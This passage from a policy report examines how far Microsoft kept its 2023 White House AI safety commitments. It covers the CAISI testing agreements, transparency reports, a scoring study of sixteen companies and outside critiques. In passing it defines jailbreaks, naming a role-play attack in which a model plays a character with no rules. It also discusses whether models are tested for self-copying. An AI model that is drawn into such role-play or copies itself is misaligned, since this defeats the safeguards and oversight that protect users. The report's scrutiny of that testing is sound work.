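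This is good evidence that Microsoft wanted the institute to survive, but weaker evidence that it wanted regulation. NIST has no regulatory powers, and the signatories ranged from Meta and Palantir to groups that campaign on AI risk, which suggests that the request posed little threat to anyone. A permanent testing body would have had far less power than the licensing regulator that Microsoft had said it supported a year earlier. Congress passed neither bill.

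### Revocation and the change to CAISI

Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House commitments survived because they were the companies' own promises and not part of the order. The institute also survived at first. A month later, Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that the institute was "effectively done for anyway". The administration was reportedly about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff, starting with recent hires, who made up most of the institute's staff. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had just announced her departure.

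That prediction was wrong. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, had praised NIST's work on AI at his confirmation hearing, and the department kept the institute going as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI became the government's main contact for companies on testing commercial AI. It also renegotiated the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's priorities.

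On May 5, 2026, Microsoft finally signed a testing agreement of its own, 21 months after OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's company xAI signed at the same time. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains what such agreements allow:

- CAISI can test models before and after their public release, in classified settings if necessary.
- Developers often hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model is able to do.
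- Experts from across government can take part and give feedback.

CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Officials had grown more worried about how such models could help hackers, particularly after Anthropic developed its Mythos model, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

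Microsoft said in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it would also develop test methods and datasets with NIST, and announced a parallel agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute. Much as in 2024, it reasoned that governments have national security expertise that companies lack. Neither announcement named a Microsoft model for testing. Microsoft promised to "share what we learn", which does not commit it to sharing the results for any particular model.

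### The voluntary review of June 2026

Four weeks later, Trump signed his own order on advanced AI. It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models 30 days before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days, but the administration dropped it after industry complaints. The National Security Agency decides which models count, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. This threshold is based on capability, the kind Microsoft had expected to last longer, though it covers only the danger of cyberattacks.

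The order also forbids agencies to impose licensing or advance approval on AI models, so only Congress could create the regime that Microsoft promised in July 2023 to support. The law firm Lathrop GPM (2026) advised clients that the voluntary review could still become one that companies feel obliged to join. Joining would be a small step for Microsoft, which had already agreed to let CAISI test models before release. The order added a suggested period of 30 days and early access for some operators of critical infrastructure.

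## What Microsoft said it had done and what outsiders found

Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept the White House commitments, so the first account of Microsoft's record came from Microsoft. It published *Progress with our AI commitments* on October 27, 2023, a few days before Britain's AI Safety Summit. In May 2024 it published its first annual transparency report, with a foreword by Brad Smith and Natasha Crampton.

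The annual report was one of Microsoft's fourteen commitments and went beyond the White House's eight. The public can verify that the company kept this commitment, because further editions came out in 2025 and 2026. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) also contains the case studies and the description of internal governance that the company had promised. Many of its figures measure effort, though. For example, employees must send high-impact uses of AI to an internal review called the Sensitive Uses program, which received 300 submissions in 2023. Microsoft didn't say how many the reviewers turned down.

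### Microsoft's account, promise by promise

In the October 2023 update, Microsoft said it had added members to its AI Red Team, which is independent of its product teams. It also said the team had built on OpenAI's own testing of the image generator DALL-E 3. This fits Microsoft's promise to have people outside the product team test its high-risk applications.

The promise about Microsoft's own highly capable models was stricter, since it required testing by outside experts. Ten months after making it, Microsoft wrote that it was still "building external red teaming capacity" for these tests, which would cover biosecurity and cybersecurity. This wasn't necessarily a breach, because the promise applied only when Microsoft released a highly capable model it had trained itself, and its main models at the time, the Phi family, were small.

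The later reports describe more testing, but they don't settle the point. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes review and red teaming of every flagship OpenAI model on Azure and every Phi release. In the *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, Microsoft announced an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents, where it funds research, some of it on cybersecurity. This could well improve Microsoft's testing, but funding research is different from giving outside experts a particular model to attack before its release.

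The 2024 report includes numerical results from one outside test, though of a product rather than a model. NewsGuard, an organization of journalists that rates news sources, tried to make Microsoft Designer produce images supporting false political stories. Of 275 images, 12 percent were problematic. Microsoft then changed the safeguards, reran the prompts that had got through, and reported 3.6 percent. The improvement may be real, but Microsoft ran the second test itself, and the two percentages aren't comparable if the rerun left out prompts that hadn't produced a problematic image the first time.

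**Image labels.** Microsoft had expected to finish marking images from Designer and Bing Image Creator by the end of 2023. It reported that by then it was automatically labeling images from Designer, Paint and the Azure version of DALL-E 3. These labels, called Content Credentials, are signed data inside the image file that record when the image was made and with what tool. The list adds two products to the original plan but omits Bing Image Creator, perhaps only because of how Microsoft grouped its products.

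An outsider can test this promise by uploading an image to a public checking tool. The label shows tampering, but only while it stays attached to the image. Microsoft acknowledged that labels can become detached and that no single method is foolproof, and it recommended adding invisible watermarks.

In July 2023 Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that works on safety research and shares information about risks. The same four companies had promised to find or set up a forum on standards for safety testing, so the part about setting up a forum is easy to confirm.

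The companies had said the recommended standards would be "clear, definite, and capable of being evaluated independently by third parties". In the 2024 report, Microsoft listed the forum's priorities, mostly as future work, and cited no finished standard of that kind. It also didn't mention the progress update that the four companies owed the White House at the end of 2023. They had never promised to publish the update, so they may have delivered it privately.

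**Help for researchers.** Microsoft had promised only to explore joining a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a government project to give academics computing power and data. In *Broadening AI innovation* (2024), Microsoft pledged $20 million in Azure computing credits, along with access to leading models. This was more than it had promised, although the credits also introduce researchers to Microsoft's cloud. It had separately promised academics more access to models, and by May 2024 it had given 212 lead researchers at 117 institutions access to OpenAI's models through Azure.

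Microsoft reported that its internal rules for generative AI follow the four functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which are to govern, map, measure and manage risks. It had also promised to attest to this in customer contracts. The 2024 report repeats that promise but doesn't show a contract or give the number of customers who had received such a statement.

### The first anniversary

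In July 2024, on the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original companies what they had done to meet each one. Microsoft and five others answered, but Inflection did not. According to Wang and colleagues, who reviewed the article, the companies could cite technical work such as red teaming and watermarking, as well as spending on safety research. Heikkilä found less evidence of progress on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report flaws and publishing reports.

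These were the companies' own short answers, so they add little independent confirmation. Heikkilä also asked outside researchers, including Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan School of Information. Hickok saw "some good practices towards their own products" but thought the companies were nowhere near good governance or the protection of rights in general. This was a judgment of the whole group, not of Microsoft specifically.

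### The study of sixteen companies

Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani made the first systematic comparison. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the official wording, and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if its own publications up to December 31, 2024, excluding leaks, news reports and outside analyses, contained enough evidence that it had met the indicator. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship, which for Microsoft was Phi-4.

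Microsoft earned 22 points, or 73.3 percent, compared with an average of 53 percent. It came fourth, one point behind Google, two behind Anthropic and three behind OpenAI. It earned full points for labeling AI content and for its bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Its weakest area was red teaming, where it earned one point out of three.

| Indicator Microsoft missed | Why Wang and colleagues gave no point |
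|---|---|
| Red teaming by outside experts | Microsoft was building capacity, but it wasn't clear that outsiders had tested its models |
| Red teaming of every listed risk | Its published testing framework left out autonomy and self-replication |
| Sharing information with government | It disclosed no separate channel for information about its own models |
| Insider threat program | It described none for Phi or its AI services |
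| Reporting safety evaluations | The Phi-4 report had safety results, but none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks |
| Reporting risks to society | They found no relevant evidence |
| Empowered trust and safety teams | Microsoft had a responsible AI council, but they found no evidence about such a team |
| Helping citizens understand AI | A series with the comedian Trevor Noah was a one-time effort |

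Some of Microsoft's misses matter much more than others. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, and only Google and Inflection earned the one for trust and safety teams. Microsoft could reasonably dispute the second miss, because it described in its 2024 report senior experts who review generative AI products and can impose further requirements before launch. That sounds like real authority, even if Microsoft doesn't call the group a trust and safety team.

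The misses on red teaming and safety reports are more serious, but they depend on which wording of the commitments is applied. Phi-4 was a small model and wasn't more powerful overall than the best models on the market, so under the July 2023 wording Microsoft may not have owed outside red teaming or a full public report for it. Wang and colleagues used the broader September wording, which makes sense for comparing sixteen companies but less sense for testing exactly what Microsoft signed.

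The miss on sharing information with government is out of date, since Microsoft signed its own testing agreement in May 2026.

### Why a zero can mean several things

The insider threat indicator shows the study's main limit. In July 2023, Microsoft promised to monitor for theft by insiders, investigate insider threats, and work with law enforcement where appropriate. Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft a zero on this indicator, even though the company wrote in its 2024 report that its security monitoring covered "both external and internal threats" where it deployed highly capable proprietary models.

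Microsoft might have received that zero because it had no serious program, because it had one but kept the details private, or because the researchers thought what it had published was too thin. A single phrase about internal threats is weak evidence of the "robust" program that the White House text called for. But a company has good reason not to tell potential thieves how it would catch them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting.

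The method can also produce too high a score, so the true figure isn't necessarily above 73.3 percent. Microsoft received its two points for protecting model weights based on its own description of its controls, which nobody outside the company tested. It received two of its three points for sharing information because it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and the researchers accepted that the forum lets members exchange information about risks. They didn't see what Microsoft had told other members. The score is best read as a measure of what Microsoft had documented, which could be more or less than what it did.

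Small differences between companies also mean little. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6 percent of them, and the whole group then settled the rest. So many scores depended on judgment that Microsoft, which finished one point behind Google, could easily have finished ahead. Its lead of twenty percentage points over the average is much more reliable.

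### Self-replication and jailbreaks

Some critics had already complained about gaps that a yes-or-no score can hide. In Transformer's July 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies' safety work, made two criticisms that concern Microsoft.

The first was that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk listed in the White House text. Meta replied that it didn't test for this specifically but did test for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor. The article contains no reply from Microsoft.

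Wang and colleagues later reached a similar view after looking at PyRIT, a tool for automating red teaming that Microsoft had released in February 2024. PyRIT covered many risks but not self-replication. This is only indirect evidence, because Microsoft could run tests that aren't in its public tool. Microsoft could also argue that small models like Phi posed little danger of self-replication, and that testing OpenAI's models for it was OpenAI's job. Even so, neither inquiry found evidence that Microsoft had run the test.

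Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) may have improved matters. For each dangerous capability it tracks, the company consults outside experts to work out who might misuse a model and how, then uses the results to guide its red teaming. A process like this could include self-replication, but having the process doesn't show that Microsoft tests for it.

Stein-Perlman also criticized the bug bounties. Microsoft, Google and Meta all had programs that technically met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The programs also excluded cases in which someone got a model to help with misuse. Microsoft knew that jailbreaks mattered, since it had released a tool to detect them in October 2023. By the time of Microsoft's 2024 report, the tool recognized four types of attack, such as asking the model to play a character who has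 no rules.

Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft full marks here because it had set up an AI bounty that included its Copilot assistant. Stein-Perlman asked what the bounty paid for. The White House text called for rewards for finding "weaknesses, such as unsafe behaviors", and a jailbreak that produces dangerous instructions seems to fit that description. Stein-Perlman has the better argument about the purpose of the promise, though he accepted that the wording was loose enough for such a bounty to comply.

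Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a group that campaigns on digital policy, complained more broadly in the same article that the companies had assembled "the trappings of really responsible AI development and use" without much follow-through. He also said outsiders didn't know what the companies' red teams tested for or found. Microsoft partly addressed this months later in the Phi-4 report, which included red-teaming results and earned a point for them.

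### Support for licensing after 2023

Microsoft's promise to support a licensing regime can be checked only against its public statements. It kept the promise through the autumn of 2023. Smith supported licensing in his Senate testimony that September, and in the safety policies it published for the British summit, Microsoft backed a "globally coordinated licensing regime" for the most capable models. That was more ambitious than a purely American system, and consistent with the July document, which had warned that model weights could easily cross borders.

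After that, licensing became less prominent. In its 2024 transparency report, Microsoft described its work with governments on NIST's framework, the AI Safety Institute Consortium and international standards. Microsoft did not mention licensing there, or the other two policies it had promised to support: know-your-customer rules and a national registry of high-risk systems. It did apply something like the know-your-customer idea to its own business, by requiring customers to register and state their intended uses before using OpenAI's models on Azure.

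In November 2024 Smith and Satya Nadella signed a joint statement on AI policy with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They called for laws that focus on people who misuse AI and avoid new barriers to starting and growing businesses. This was technically compatible with Microsoft's licensing proposal, which would have covered only a small number of very advanced models, so most start-ups would never have needed a license. But the emphasis had moved a long way since 2023, because the joint statement was mainly about keeping regulation from hindering businesses.

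Smith continued in that direction in his May 2025 Senate testimony, focusing on what the United States needed to compete in AI, including electricity, skilled workers and exports, rather than on a licensing regulator. A month later, Humphries called for one national approach to frontier safety, which could include licensing, but he didn't ask for it.

By July 2026 Smith sounded more worried, closer to the tone of 2023, and told Fortune that the government lacked the tools it needed. "Tools" could mean better tests, more staff or new legal powers, so the remark alone isn't a renewed call for licensing.

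Microsoft's position therefore seems to have changed in practice, though none of these statements withdrew the promise. Politics may explain much of the change. In 2023 Smith had a bipartisan Senate framework to endorse. By 2025 the White House was hostile to the idea of licensing, and a company that kept asking for it would have had little chance of getting it. Still, Microsoft had promised to support the development of a licensing regime, and its support was clearest in the first few months.
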